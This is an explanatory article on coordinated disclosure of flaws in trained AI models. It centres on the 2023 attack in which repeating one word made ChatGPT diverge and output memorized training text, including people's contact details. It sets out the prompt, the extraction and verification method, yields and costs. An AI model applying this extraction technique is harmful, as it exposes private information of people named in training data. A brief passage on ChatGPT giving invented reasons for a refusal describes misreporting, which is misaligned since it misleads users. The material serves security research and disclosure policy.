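# Disclosing flaws in trained AI models, such as training data extraction, as security vulnerabilities

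## What a flaw in a trained model is, and how vulnerabilities are disclosed

A model-level flaw is an exploitable weakness that comes from an AI model's trained weights rather than from the code that serves the model to users. The best-known example dates from 2023, when researchers got ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to output passages of its training text. They reported the attack to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. This procedure comes from software security, where people who find a flaw in a program commonly give its maker time to fix it before disclosing it publicly. The procedure only partly suits trained models, and companies and researchers still disagree about which findings it should cover.

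### Weights, training and memorization

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs the model over a huge body of text, measures how badly it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights are fixed, and the model uses them to assign a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. In an example from *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), a model given "The dog barked at the" may assign "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". To generate text, software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. It can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw at random, in which case the same prompt can give different outputs on different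 runs.

The weights contain no folder of documents, and even the people who build a model typically can't say which pieces of training text it retains or where. Some of that text nevertheless comes back word for word. Researchers call this memorization, and a little arithmetic shows what it amounts to. The probability that a model outputs a given passage of n tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in turn:

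P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of one half, it will produce the whole passage about once in 10^15 attempts, which is effectively never. At 0.9 per token, it will produce the passage in about 0.5% of attempts, so someone who tries a thousand times will almost certainly see it at least once. At 0.99, it will do so in about 60% of attempts. Memorization is therefore a matter of degree, and an attacker who can send many prompts is more likely to extract a passage. Lemley and Cooper's experiments are consistent with this. For many books, one verbatim run of 50 tokens may turn up among hundreds of outputs that don't match.

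Training data extraction means getting a model to output memorized training text. Lemley and Cooper report that a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was enough to make Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta lets anyone download, generate a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book, with a 99.2% match on simple measures of textual similarity. They then tried the same procedure on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey that was also in the training data. The model produced plausible prose, and even names of characters that the prompt had left out, but it did not reproduce the book. It may still have memorized parts of *Sandman Slim*, because another prompt might have worked. Successful extraction is good evidence of memorization, provided the method rules out chance matches, while unsuccessful extraction is weak evidence against it. This difference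 matters when a developer claims to have fixed an extraction flaw.

Repetition in the training data is the best-documented reason a model memorizes one passage and not another. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, cites a 2022 experiment in which models trained on raw data output ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained on data with duplicates removed. Larger models also memorize more, and longer prompts from the original text extract more of it.

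Repetition doesn't fully explain memorization, though. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of research models with public training data. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Some memorized passages occurred more than five times in the training data. The rest of the training kept pushing the weights away from these passages, and repetition seems to have restored the memorization. Others occurred five times or fewer and stayed memorized because the rest of the training barely disturbed them. The samples were small (32 passages in each group), but if the pattern holds, removing duplicates will reduce memorization without ending it.

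In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman proposed a theory that a learning system may need to memorize rare and atypical examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. The theory is about the labels attached to examples, such as the name of the object in a photograph, so it doesn't follow that a language model has to store whole paragraphs.

### Base models, aligned models and the product around them

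A base model is trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers turn a base model into an aligned model by training it further, often with human ratings of its answers, until it responds as an assistant and refuses some requests.

This extra training changes what the model tends to output but does not necessarily remove what it has memorized. Xiong and colleagues describe a study of code-writing models in which examples memorized during fine-tuning, one stage of training, mostly persisted through a later stage that used reinforcement learning. This evidence is fairly narrow because it covers one kind of model and one kind of data. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT is stronger evidence. Its prompts caused divergence, in which the model lapsed from assistant-style answers into base-model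 text, and it output memorized passages.

Most people only use production models, which companies run on their own servers inside several layers of ordinary software. Filters check the model's inputs and outputs and can block either without changing the weights. An API (application programming interface) lets other programs send prompts and receive answers. An application on top, such as the ChatGPT website, adds user accounts, stored conversations and sometimes connections to documents or other services. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide that grew out of work at Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes roughly this arrangement, with the model as one component of a larger information system.

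The layering is partly deliberate. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less harm. The product can therefore withhold a passage that the model has memorized. An open-weight model such as Llama lacks this protection, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's filters.

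### One file, two leaks

Suppose a company trains a model on a file of customer emails. An outsider could end up reading those emails in two different ways.

In the first case, an engineer sets the wrong permissions on the storage server, and the outsider downloads the file. This is an application flaw, and the model plays no part in it. The cause is a specific setting that somebody can find and correct. Correcting it closes that route, and anyone with access to the settings can check that it is closed.

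In the second case, the storage is locked and every program works as intended. The outsider types the opening line of an email into the chatbot, and the model produces the rest. This is a model-level flaw. There is no faulty line of code to correct, and deleting the file from the server doesn't remove the text from the model, because the weights already encode it. Kiribuchi and colleagues make the same distinction between "direct data theft" and attacks that recover training data by observing a model's inputs and outputs.

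In the second case, the company can add a filter that blocks the emails the company knows about, or train the model to refuse such requests. It can also address the cause by changing the weights, either by altering the existing ones or by training again without the file. Eichin and colleagues did something similar to altering existing weights in Pythia. They removed memorization by intervening on a small set of influential weights, but they started from passages they already knew the model had memorized.

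A developer can also try to prevent memorization during training, as the developers of the open model *Apertus* (2025) did. They used a method called Goldfish Loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the error calculation so that the model is never trained to predict every token of a passage. To test it, they planted passages from Project Gutenberg books in the training data up to 128 times each and later prompted the models with openings of up to 5,000 tokens. Neither of the two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, reproduced the passages at any tested setting. The developers ran these tests themselves, on base models and planted text. The method also has to be in place before training starts, so it does little to fix a flaw reported after release.

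Security researchers distinguish a vulnerability, a flaw that somebody could attack, from an exploit, a particular attack that uses it. For the leaky chatbot, the vulnerability is the memorized file, and the exploit is the prompt that extracts it. Blocking that prompt stops one exploit, but another prompt may still extract the same text, and an outsider who can only type into the chatbot can't directly tell whether the model still contains the text.

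### Coordinated disclosure and the 90 days

Coordinated disclosure normally has four steps. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, meaning the company or project responsible for the product. The vendor confirms the flaw, usually by reproducing it, and then releases a fix. Finally, the finder publishes the details so that users understand why they should update and other developers can look for the same mistake. The period between report and publication, when the details are kept private, is called the embargo. It gives the vendor time to work on a fix before attackers can learn of the flaw from the publication, but an indefinite embargo could let a slow vendor leave its users exposed to attackers who found the flaw on their own.

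The usual 90 days come largely from Project Zero, a team at Google that hunts for unknown flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's own. In a post on its security blog, Google (2015) extended Project Zero's existing 90-day deadline to the rest of the company and called it a "middle-of-the-road" choice. CERT, a body that coordinates vulnerability reports, used 45 days, the Zero Day Initiative used 120, and Yahoo already used 90. So the number was a compromise, defended mainly by the fact that vendors could meet it: of the 154 Project Zero bugs fixed by then, 85% had a fix within 90 days. (That percentage leaves out bugs that were still unfixed, so it flatters the vendors a little.)

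Project Zero changed this rule in 2021. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor that released a patch within the 90 days got another 30 days before publication, to let users install it. For example, a flaw patched on day 47 was published on day 77, while an unpatched flaw was published on day 90. This policy was in force in 2023, when the finders of the ChatGPT attack approached OpenAI, and it ended on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now publishes 90 days after the report whether or not a fix exists, with few exceptions. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Her reason is that language models have made it much quicker to find bugs and to work out an attack from a published patch.

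Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly shortened its disclosure deadlines in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For bugs it reports to other vendors from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. It says the older norms assumed that bugs were fixed at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug in the meantime.

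The embargo also assumes that one vendor is responsible for the product, that the vendor can identify a discrete defect, and that users can install a patch. Even ordinary software does not always fit these assumptions. Willis (2025), also writing for Project Zero, pointed out that the maker of a chip driver may finish a fix long before phone makers build it into their products, and that a user's phone remains vulnerable until the update is installed.

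Identifying the responsible vendor can be similarly complicated with trained models, since one company may train a model, another may host it and a third may build an application on it. The defect is also harder to identify precisely than a software bug, for the reasons illustrated by the email example. Silvanovich concedes that deciding whether a bug is fixed has always been difficult, particularly for code that vendors don't ship to users, and a production model running on a company's servers is close to an extreme case of such code.

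The patch assumption fails for both production and open-weight models, but for opposite reasons. A production model is easier to patch than usual, because the developer changes the model or its filters and every user gets the change without installing anything. An open-weight model cannot be patched this way, because the developer can release a better version but cannot change the copies that people have already taken. A deadline can still be useful in that case, but mostly as a warning to people who run the model. Existing practice leaves some room for slow repairs. Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, and Anthropic says it will agree on a separate timeline when a fix requires changes to a technical specification. It seems reasonable to treat flaws that only retraining can remove the same way, though neither policy mentions them.

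The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program and bug bounties also affect what happens to a report. The CVE Program gives a product's vulnerability a public identifier, a CVE ID, so that vendors, researchers and users can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. People disagree about whether a weakness in trained weights should receive one. In a bug bounty program, a company pays outsiders for reports of vulnerabilities. Each program has a scope, which lists what it accepts and excludes, and companies differ on whether it covers a model that reproduces its training data.

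Three questions are worth asking about any flaw in a trained model. Was the finding in scope for the program that received it? Did the developer change the weights, a filter, only the response to one prompt, or nothing? Who was told, and did that include other companies whose models might have the same weakness?

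## The 2023 repeated-word attack on ChatGPT: how it worked and what it recovered

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it output passages of its training text. The team, from Google DeepMind and five universities, attacked gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sold to programmers through its API. They told OpenAI about the attack at the end of August 2023 and published on 28 November. The attack no longer works in its original form.

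The prompt was trivial. Most of the work went into showing that the model's odd output was training data, because OpenAI keeps its training data secret.

### Two definitions of memorization

Write X for the training set and Gen(p) for the text that a model generates from a prompt p. Nasr and colleagues use two definitions, both of which require a word-for-word match:

- A passage x from X is *extractably memorized* if somebody with no access to X can construct a prompt p for which Gen(p) = x.
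- A passage x is *discoverably memorized* if some training document contains p followed directly by x, and Gen(p) = x.

Discoverable memorization is much easier to measure than extractable memorization. The tester cuts a training document in two, prompts the model with the first part and checks whether it outputs the second, much as Lemley and Cooper did with the opening of Harry Potter. But only someone who already has the text can run this test. Extractable memorization is what an outsider can get, so it is the kind that matters for a security report.

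Before 2023, the two measures gave very different results. In 2021, some of the same researchers had extracted about 600 passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and confirmed each one by searching Google by hand. Those passages made up roughly 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. Tests of discoverable memorization found that many models could reproduce about 1% of their training data when given 50 tokens of context, which is 100,000 times as much. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the gap arose mostly because researchers checking by hand had missed nearly all of the training data that existing attacks extracted, rather than because outsiders could extract very little.

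### How the team recognized training text

Some research models have public training data, which a program can search for the models' output. For models with secret training data, the team built a substitute by removing duplicate documents from four large public collections of training text (The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) and merging them into a 9-terabyte reference corpus. If a long passage of a model's output appears word for word in this corpus, the text was on the internet before the model produced it, and the model almost certainly learned it there.

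Searching 9 terabytes once for every stretch of output would take far too long, so the team used a suffix array, a kind of sorted index. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end. The word "banana" has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Any string that occurs in the text begins at least one of its suffixes. To find out whether "nan" occurs in "banana", a program compares it with the suffix in the middle of the sorted list. Because "nan" comes later alphabetically, the program discards the earlier half and repeats the process until it reaches "nana", which begins with "nan". Doubling the length of the text adds one more comparison, so a text with a trillion positions needs about 40 comparisons.

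The index took up 45 terabytes, too much to hold in one machine's memory, so the team split it into 32 parts and loaded them one at a time. Building it and running every search in the paper took three weeks on a single large rented computer. An attacker needs this only to check extracted text, not to extract it.

The team counted a match only if it was at least 50 tokens long, or about 38 words, because people often write the same short phrases. In one transcript, for example, the ten-token phrase "I mean, it was dark, but" matched the corpus. To find out how long a chance match could be, the team looked for overlaps with news articles written after the RedPajama collection was complete, where any shared text other than a quotation had to be a coincidence. They found no overlap longer than 25 tokens and doubled that number to be safe. They also discarded degenerate matches, such as runs of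 blank space or lists of numbers.

The team admits that the choice of 50 is somewhat arbitrary. When they tried other thresholds, the totals changed but the comparisons between models stayed much the same.

This method undercounts memorized text. The corpus is not OpenAI's actual training set, so the method misses any memorized passage absent from the four collections, and a single changed word in the middle of a passage can break the match. False positives seem much less of a worry, because the recovered strings included a Bitcoin address and working web addresses with long random parts, which a model has practically no chance of inventing.

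### What random prompts extracted from other models

For the older extraction method, the team cut random five-token snippets from 100 megabytes of Wikipedia text and prompted a model to continue each one. They generated a billion tokens from each of 17 models with downloadable weights and a smaller sample from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions but not to hold a conversation. The table gives some of the results.

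| Model | Weights (billions) | Share of output tokens inside a 50-token match | Distinct 50-token sequences found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RedPajama | 7 | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | undisclosed | 0.852% | not given |
| LLaMA | 65 | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |
| Pythia | 6.9 | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.515% | 1,322,674 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 | 0.135% | 165,628 |
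| Falcon | 40 | 0.122% | 199,520 |
| OPT | 1.3 | 0.031% | 38,941 |

Both columns of results matter because a model that output the same license text a thousand times would have a high rate but reveal almost nothing. RedPajama's rate is nearly twice LLaMA's, but LLaMA produced slightly more distinct sequences.

Every model output some memorized text, and within a family the larger models generally output more. Size doesn't explain the differences between families, since Mistral 7B produced about thirteen times as many distinct memorized sequences as a Falcon model of the same size. The choice of reference corpus probably doesn't explain that gap either, because the corpus includes part of Falcon's own training data, which should have raised Falcon's count. Training length is a likelier factor. The OPT models, which memorized little, had relatively little training for their size, while LLaMA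 had a lot.

Removing duplicates from the training data, as is usually advised, did not reduce extraction from Pythia 6.9B. The version trained on deduplicated text produced memorized text at a slightly higher rate than the standard version (0.596% against 0.548%) and about as many distinct memorized sequences. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to coarse deduplication, which leaves many repeated passages inside documents that are otherwise different.

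The team also compared the two definitions on GPT-Neo 6B, using 16,647 training sequences that earlier researchers had tested for discoverable memorization. Of these, 5,010 were discoverable, 2,417 were extractable, and 1,799 were both. Prompting with random snippets therefore recovered a bit more than a third of the sequences the model was already known to have memorized, though it took several hundred billion tokens of output. It also recovered 618 sequences that the standard test had missed. The team suspects the test missed them because it used greedy decoding and therefore tried only one continuation.

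### Why ChatGPT looked safe

None of these models is a chatbot, and on gpt-3.5-turbo the random-snippet method appeared to fail, for two reasons.

One is the chat format. A base model would complete a half-finished sentence from Wikipedia, but ChatGPT places the user's text inside a template with markers that show who is speaking, and the model starts writing only after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The half-finished sentence therefore reaches the model as a complete message, and the model replies to it.

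The other reason is alignment training. The team asked ChatGPT to write out the beginning of a passage about the BBC, stopping just before the number of staff, and then continue it. ChatGPT apologized and replied that the user hadn't provided complete information. The team later showed that the model had memorized the passage.

The researchers tried to adapt the old method by giving the model five random tokens and asking it to copy them and keep going. Typically it copied the tokens, greeted the user and offered to help. Across 50 million tokens of such output, only 0.02% fell inside a 50-token match, which is lower than the rate for the smallest OPT model and about one fortieth of the rate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

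gpt-3.5-turbo may have memorized just as much text as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, with its chat training keeping that text from coming out. The two related models came from one company and were presumably about the same size, so it was hard to see why one would have memorized 40 times as much as the other. An auditor using the best methods then available could still reasonably have concluded that ChatGPT had memorized very little.

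### Repeating one word

According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a blog post the team published alongside the paper, Milad Nasr came across the attack in July 2023 while working on something else. He noticed that ChatGPT sometimes behaved strangely when a prompt told it to say "poem poem poem". The team didn't understand what they had until about three weeks later, when they found long stretches of the output in The Pile.

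The prompt told the model to repeat a word forever and then gave the word, for example "poem", fifty times. The model typically wrote "poem" several hundred times, then diverged into unrelated text in the style of an ordinary web page. Much of this text was nonsense. In one transcript, where the word was "book", the model drifted into rambling reviews of fantasy novels that included a list of one writer's works matching published text word for word.

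The team could also cause divergence by prompting with a single token, and the model often diverged after fewer than 200 repetitions, so neither the fifty copies nor the word "forever" was essential.

To turn this into a large-scale extraction, they did the following:

1. They sent the prompt many times, with many different words.
2. They discarded the repeated words at the start of each answer and kept whatever came after the divergence.
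3. They searched the reference corpus for every 50-token stretch of the remaining text.

The prompt contains nothing from the training data except one common word, so the attack is a clear case of extractable memorization. The attacker cannot choose which passage the model outputs, so the attack is of little use for finding a particular person's phone number, since the attacker could only keep running it and hope the number appeared.

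The amount of memorized text the attack recovered depended on the repeated word. "Company" yielded 164 times as much as "know". Some words caused divergence less often, and others caused it but yielded less training text afterwards.

### What $200 of queries recovered

Nasr and colleagues first reported extracting over 10,000 distinct memorized passages with $200 of queries, or at most two cents per passage. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), gives the exact count as 27,171 for the same $200, or about 0.7 cents per passage.

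The attack produced memorized output at 150 times the rate of the random-snippet method, which implies that roughly 3% of the output tokens fell inside a match, about three times the rate of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The blog post reports a rate above 5% in the strongest configuration. The large majority of the output was still not recognizable training data.

The model produced over 93% of the passages only once, which suggests that many more could be extracted. Most were short, but several hundred exceeded 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, exceeded 4,000. The passages included paragraphs from novels, the whole of Poe's poem "The Raven", the abstract of an article in *Nature*, fragments of JavaScript, copyright notices, and explicit material, which appeared mostly when the repeated word was itself explicit. In a few cases the model joined two memorized texts,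 such as two software licenses.

To measure how much personal information the attack recovered, the researchers searched 15,000 of the generated texts for phone and fax numbers, email and street addresses, social media handles, web addresses, names and birthdays. They used fixed search patterns and also asked a language model to flag anything sensitive, which caught addresses written in unusual ways. Then they looked up each candidate in the reference corpus to rule out invented ones. They found memorized personal information in 16.9% of the texts. When a text contained something that looked like personal information, it was real 85.8% of the time.

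The 16.9% figure describes output from the attack, not ordinary ChatGPT answers. Its categories are also broad, which may be why the paper elsewhere reports recovering the details of only "dozens of individuals". In the 2025 version, Nasr and colleagues counted only phone numbers and email addresses and found them in 1,455 of 15,309 divergent texts, or 9.5%. They warn that the automatic tools they used make mistakes. The 9.5% figure is probably a better guide to how often the attack exposed somebody's contact details, although some of these surely belonged to businesses. The text had been on the public web at some point, so the attack didn't reveal secrets in the strict sense, but it could recover details that their owners had since taken down.

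### What the corpus missed

The reference corpus was only a substitute for OpenAI's data, so the team checked how many matches it lacked. They took 494 samples of ChatGPT's output, searched Google by hand for each 50-token stretch, and recorded whether it appeared nearly verbatim on a web page. They found 150 samples on the web but only 70 in the corpus, so the automatic method caught fewer than half of the samples that could be traced by hand.

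Some of the gap may arise because the manual search accepted near matches. A web page found in 2023 may also be newer than the model's training data. Even so, a factor of two is large and seems inconsistent with another of the team's estimates. They searched smaller and smaller pieces of the corpus, extended the resulting curve, and predicted that searching a corpus twice as large would find only about 20% more. That prediction assumes that the extra text would be similar to what they already had. The manual search suggests that ChatGPT had also memorized kinds of text that the four collections cover poorly.

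A real attacker without a 9-terabyte index would have to guess which outputs are memorized. The team tested a score from earlier research that compares how predictable a text is to the model with how well an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Text that is very predictable to the model but doesn't compress well is more likely to be memorized. Nasr and colleagues describe the method's precision as high, but they report a little over 30% when checked by web search. This is about the same as the share of the 494 samples that were on the web to begin with (150, or 30%), so the evidence that the score helps is weak. An attacker could paste the promising passages into a search engine, as the team did.

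### Testing the model with its own leaked text

For the first time, the team had a set of passages that were almost certainly in ChatGPT's training data, so they could run the standard test for discoverable memorization on the model. They gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages and asked it for the rest.

gpt-3.5-turbo produced the correct ending for 3.5% of the passages and came close for another 4%. It had already output every one of these passages in full, so the standard test missed more than 90% of the memorization that was known to be there. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, given the same openings, completed 75% of them exactly.

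A differently trained relative had also memorized most of the passages recovered from the chat model. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that alignment had hidden the memorized text without removing it. The text probably entered both models during their initial training on web data, and OpenAI's later work to turn one of them into a chatbot didn't erase it. An outside auditor, who could test only the chat model, was therefore badly placed to find the problem. The blog post recommends that developers test the base model, the aligned model and the whole product, because testing the aligned model alone can miss an underlying flaw.

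It is less clear why ChatGPT had memorized so much. The team guessed that OpenAI had trained it on the same data many times. This would be sensible because a small model trained for longer can match a larger one and is cheaper to run. In a separate test on research models, more passes over the data made more of it extractable. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the guess.

### The gigabyte estimate

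The team also estimated that an attacker with more money could have extracted about a gigabyte of text. This estimate has attracted a good deal of attention, but it is much less certain than the other results.

Estimating the total number of memorized passages from a sample is like estimating the number of fish in a lake. A researcher nets 100 fish, marks them, puts them back and nets another 100. If 10 of these are marked, the first catch was about a tenth of the population, so the lake holds around 1,000 fish. The calculation only works if every fish is equally easy to catch. A model outputs some memorized passages often and others very rarely, so the method would give too low a total.

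Nasr and colleagues used the Good-Turing estimator, which uses the number of items seen only once to predict how likely the next item is to be new. If nearly every item in a sample appears only once, as in the ChatGPT data, most further finds will be new. This gave an estimate of at least 1.5 million distinct memorized 50-token sequences.

The researchers didn't trust this number either. They had tried the estimator on GPT-Neo 6B, where they could afford to keep generating and see whether its predictions came true. It consistently guessed too low until they had extracted about 500 million sequences, and their ChatGPT sample was more than 1,000 times smaller than that. So they compared growth curves. ChatGPT yielded new sequences faster than any of the public models at the same stage. If its curve went on to follow the shape of GPT-Neo 6B's, the total would reach hundreds of millions of 50-token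 sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. (The two units fit together if the sequences overlap heavily, as neighboring stretches of one passage do. Each additional sequence then adds about one token, or roughly five characters.)

The borrowed curve is the weak point because a model's early output is a poor guide to its total. In the team's own data, Pythia 1.4B at first produced more new sequences than GPT-Neo 6B, but its supply began to run out after tens of billions of tokens, and GPT-Neo overtook it. ChatGPT's curve showed little sign of flattening, but the sample covered only the very beginning. The researchers expected the true figure to be even higher than a gigabyte, partly because their corpus missed so much. They may be right, but the data can't really settle it.

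According to the blog post, the attack recovered several megabytes of training data for about $200. Extracting a gigabyte would therefore have cost tens of thousands of dollars, even if the yield had never dropped, and nobody is known to have tried. A gigabyte would also be a tiny part of the training data, about 0.01% of even the 9-terabyte reference corpus.

### Two claims about the attack's limits

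Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the attack was "specific to this model" and that, to the best of their knowledge, it didn't work on any other production model they had tested. This mattered for disclosure because it suggested that only OpenAI had an urgent problem to fix.

Later evidence supports a narrower version of the claim. In the 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues added the words "at the time of discovery" and reported that the attack had failed on GPT-4. They also ran it on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model released after the original paper. Gemini diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, and 0.35% of the tokens in those divergent answers were memorized text, from 23 different training documents. The experiment cost $113, or about $5 per document. All 12 open models they tested also diverged, some most of the time, but those with reported figures almost never went on to output training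 text. Google repeated the test for *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on its next generation of models, and found divergence in about 59% of attempts, with about 0.2% of the resulting text memorized.

Divergence was a common weakness of language models in 2023 and for some time afterwards, but gpt-3.5-turbo was unusual in how much training text it produced once it diverged. The original wording does not clearly separate these two points, so a developer who read only that sentence might have seen no reason to test its own model.

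The researchers also claimed that only single-token words caused the model to diverge. In their tests, words of two or more tokens never did. The model either kept repeating the word correctly or replied that doing so would not be productive. They measured the difference on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because OpenAI's API returned token probabilities for that model but not for gpt-3.5-turbo. After about 250 repetitions of a one-token word, the probability that the model would repeat it again fell quickly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% after several thousand repetitions.

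The team had no firm explanation, but they suspected that a long run of one token affects the model like the marker for the start of a new document. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) later found support for a similar account in open models. The team based the single-token claim on the words and prompts they had tried. A developer who accepted the claim could expect to stop the attack by blocking prompts that repeat one token many times.

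## How the attack was disclosed to OpenAI and what changed afterwards

The researchers sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August 2023 and published the paper 90 days later. By then, other people's transcripts of the same odd behavior had been online for almost four months.

| Date in 2023 | Days since the first observation | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 July | 0 | Milad Nasr notices that ChatGPT behaves strangely when told to repeat "poem" |
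| 31 July | 20 | The team's first search finds long stretches of the output in The Pile |
| Early August | 21 to 30 | Other people post the same behavior without recognizing the text |
| 30 August | 50 | The team sends OpenAI a draft |
| 28 November | 140 | The team publishes |

Nasr and colleagues cited Project Zero's policy as their model and, like Project Zero, counted the 90 days from the report. They did not use the extra 30 days that the policy then allowed after a patch. The extra time would have served little purpose because ChatGPT's users had no update to install.

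The team told OpenAI 30 days after recognizing the training text. A short warning on 1 August would have started the disclosure period a month sooner. But a draft paper is harder to dismiss than a strange transcript, which is easy to mistake for a glitch.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that several independent researchers found the underlying exploit in early August but, like their own team in July, didn't realize that the model was reproducing training data. BGR, a technology news site, presented a similar case as a malfunction. A Reddit user had told ChatGPT to respond with nothing but the letter A as many times as it could, and after complying for a while, the chatbot began producing what looked like text from a website.

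Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, describe a related discovery at Dropbox, the file-storage company where they worked. In April 2023, Dropbox's security staff found that long runs of repeated characters could make ChatGPT ignore its instructions and produce unrelated text. Dropbox published this finding that summer on its blog and on GitHub, and treated the unrelated text as hallucination, meaning text the model had made up.

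### What the embargo could protect

Because the prompt was already public by early August, the embargo could hide only that some of the output was training data, along with practical details such as which words worked best and how little the queries cost. An attacker could have recognized the training data by pasting a few passages into a search engine. Nobody is known to have done so before November, so the embargo may have worked, but an attacker who collected email addresses this way would have had no reason to announce it.

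Unusually, most of the people at risk were those whose contact details happened to be in the training text, rather than OpenAI's customers. They had no patch to install and no way of knowing that they were affected, so they were safer only once OpenAI blocked the attack. The value of the 90 days therefore depends largely on when OpenAI did that, which is uncertain.

The August posts also weaken the case for long embargoes in general. When Anthropic shortened its deadlines in 2026, it argued that the old norms were based on the false assumption that nobody else would find the same bug. In this case, several people found the same behavior within a month.

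### Telling the makers of open models

The team also sent its results to the makers of the other models it studied, including LLaMA, Mistral, Falcon, OPT, GPT-Neo and RedPajama. Unlike the ChatGPT attack, the extraction method that worked on these models, prompting with random snippets of Wikipedia, had been public since 2021. Their developers also could not change the copies that people had already downloaded.

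Developers of open models could still clean the data more carefully for their next model or publish the measured extraction rate next to the download link. Companies that run a downloaded model in their own products could add their own checks on its output, but only after the paper came out. The 90-day wait therefore did little for users of open models.

The researchers do not report warning companies whose production models they had not attacked successfully. Google was one of these companies, but it knew about the attack because most of the team worked at Google DeepMind. Google released its Gemini models after the paper appeared, and Gemini 1.5 Pro still diverged often.

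### What outsiders saw OpenAI change

Reporters tried the attack in the week of publication. 404 Media reported in *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* that it could not replicate the result and that a summary of its request read "Repeating 'poem' request denied". Dark Reading also failed to reproduce it for *Simple Hacking Technique Can Extract ChatGPT Training Data* and could not tell whether OpenAI had addressed the cause. These tests are weak evidence of a fix, because the attack succeeded only some of the time even before any fix. The reporters also seem to have used the ChatGPT website, while the researchers had attacked the model through the API.

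A clearer change came a few days later. On 4 December, 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* that ChatGPT now flagged such requests as breaking its rules. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* quotes the warning that the request "may violate our content policy or terms of service".

Candid.Technology's *OpenAI restricts repeating words to counter divergence attack* reports that the blocking affected only a few words on GPT-3.5 but most prompts to repeat a word on GPT-4. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why* recounts that when Business Insider asked ChatGPT to repeat "computer" forever, it refused without mentioning the rules. The reasons for refusing quoted in that article came from the chatbot itself. They are weak evidence of OpenAI's policy, because a model can produce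 a plausible explanation for a restriction it has no information about.

OpenAI's written rules did not prohibit asking for repeated words. Its terms of use of 14 March 2023, issued four months before Nasr noticed the flaw, prohibited automated methods of extracting data or output "except as permitted through the API" (OpenAI, 2023). The business terms it issued in November contain a similar clause and exception (OpenAI, 2023). Typing one request into the website is hardly an automated method, and the researchers had used the API, so it is unclear which rule the warning referred to. A warning does little to stop a determined attacker, though it may discourage researchers who want to check whether the fix works.

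OpenAI does not appear to have commented publicly on the attack. It did not immediately reply to 404 Media or Dark Reading, and the CPO Magazine article *Security Researchers* reported that the company had issued no statement and that the extent of the patch was unclear.

OpenAI came closest to commenting on the attack in January 2024, when it was responding to a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times*, not to the researchers. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called verbatim output of training text a "rare bug" that it was working to drive to zero, and said the newspaper might have "intentionally manipulated prompts" to get its examples. Manipulated prompts may matter in a copyright case, but they are no defense against a security report, because attackers manipulate prompts on purpose.

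### When the filter appeared

Breitenbach and Wood give inconsistent accounts of when OpenAI introduced its first filter, which rejected prompts containing long runs of a single repeated token. They write that OpenAI introduced it after the paper was published, but also that OpenAI had begun filtering "by the time of" the paper's release. OpenAI has not published a date.

Their own tests show that OpenAI must have introduced the filter between 26 October 2023 and 4 January 2024. The paper came out in the middle of that period. On the first date, they sent gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, a version that accepts longer prompts, two questions separated by 16,000 copies of the token for "dog". The API accepted the prompt, but the model ignored the first question and repeated the sentence "It is to be a good person" until it reached its length limit. On the second date, the API refused a prompt that repeated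 the token for "I".

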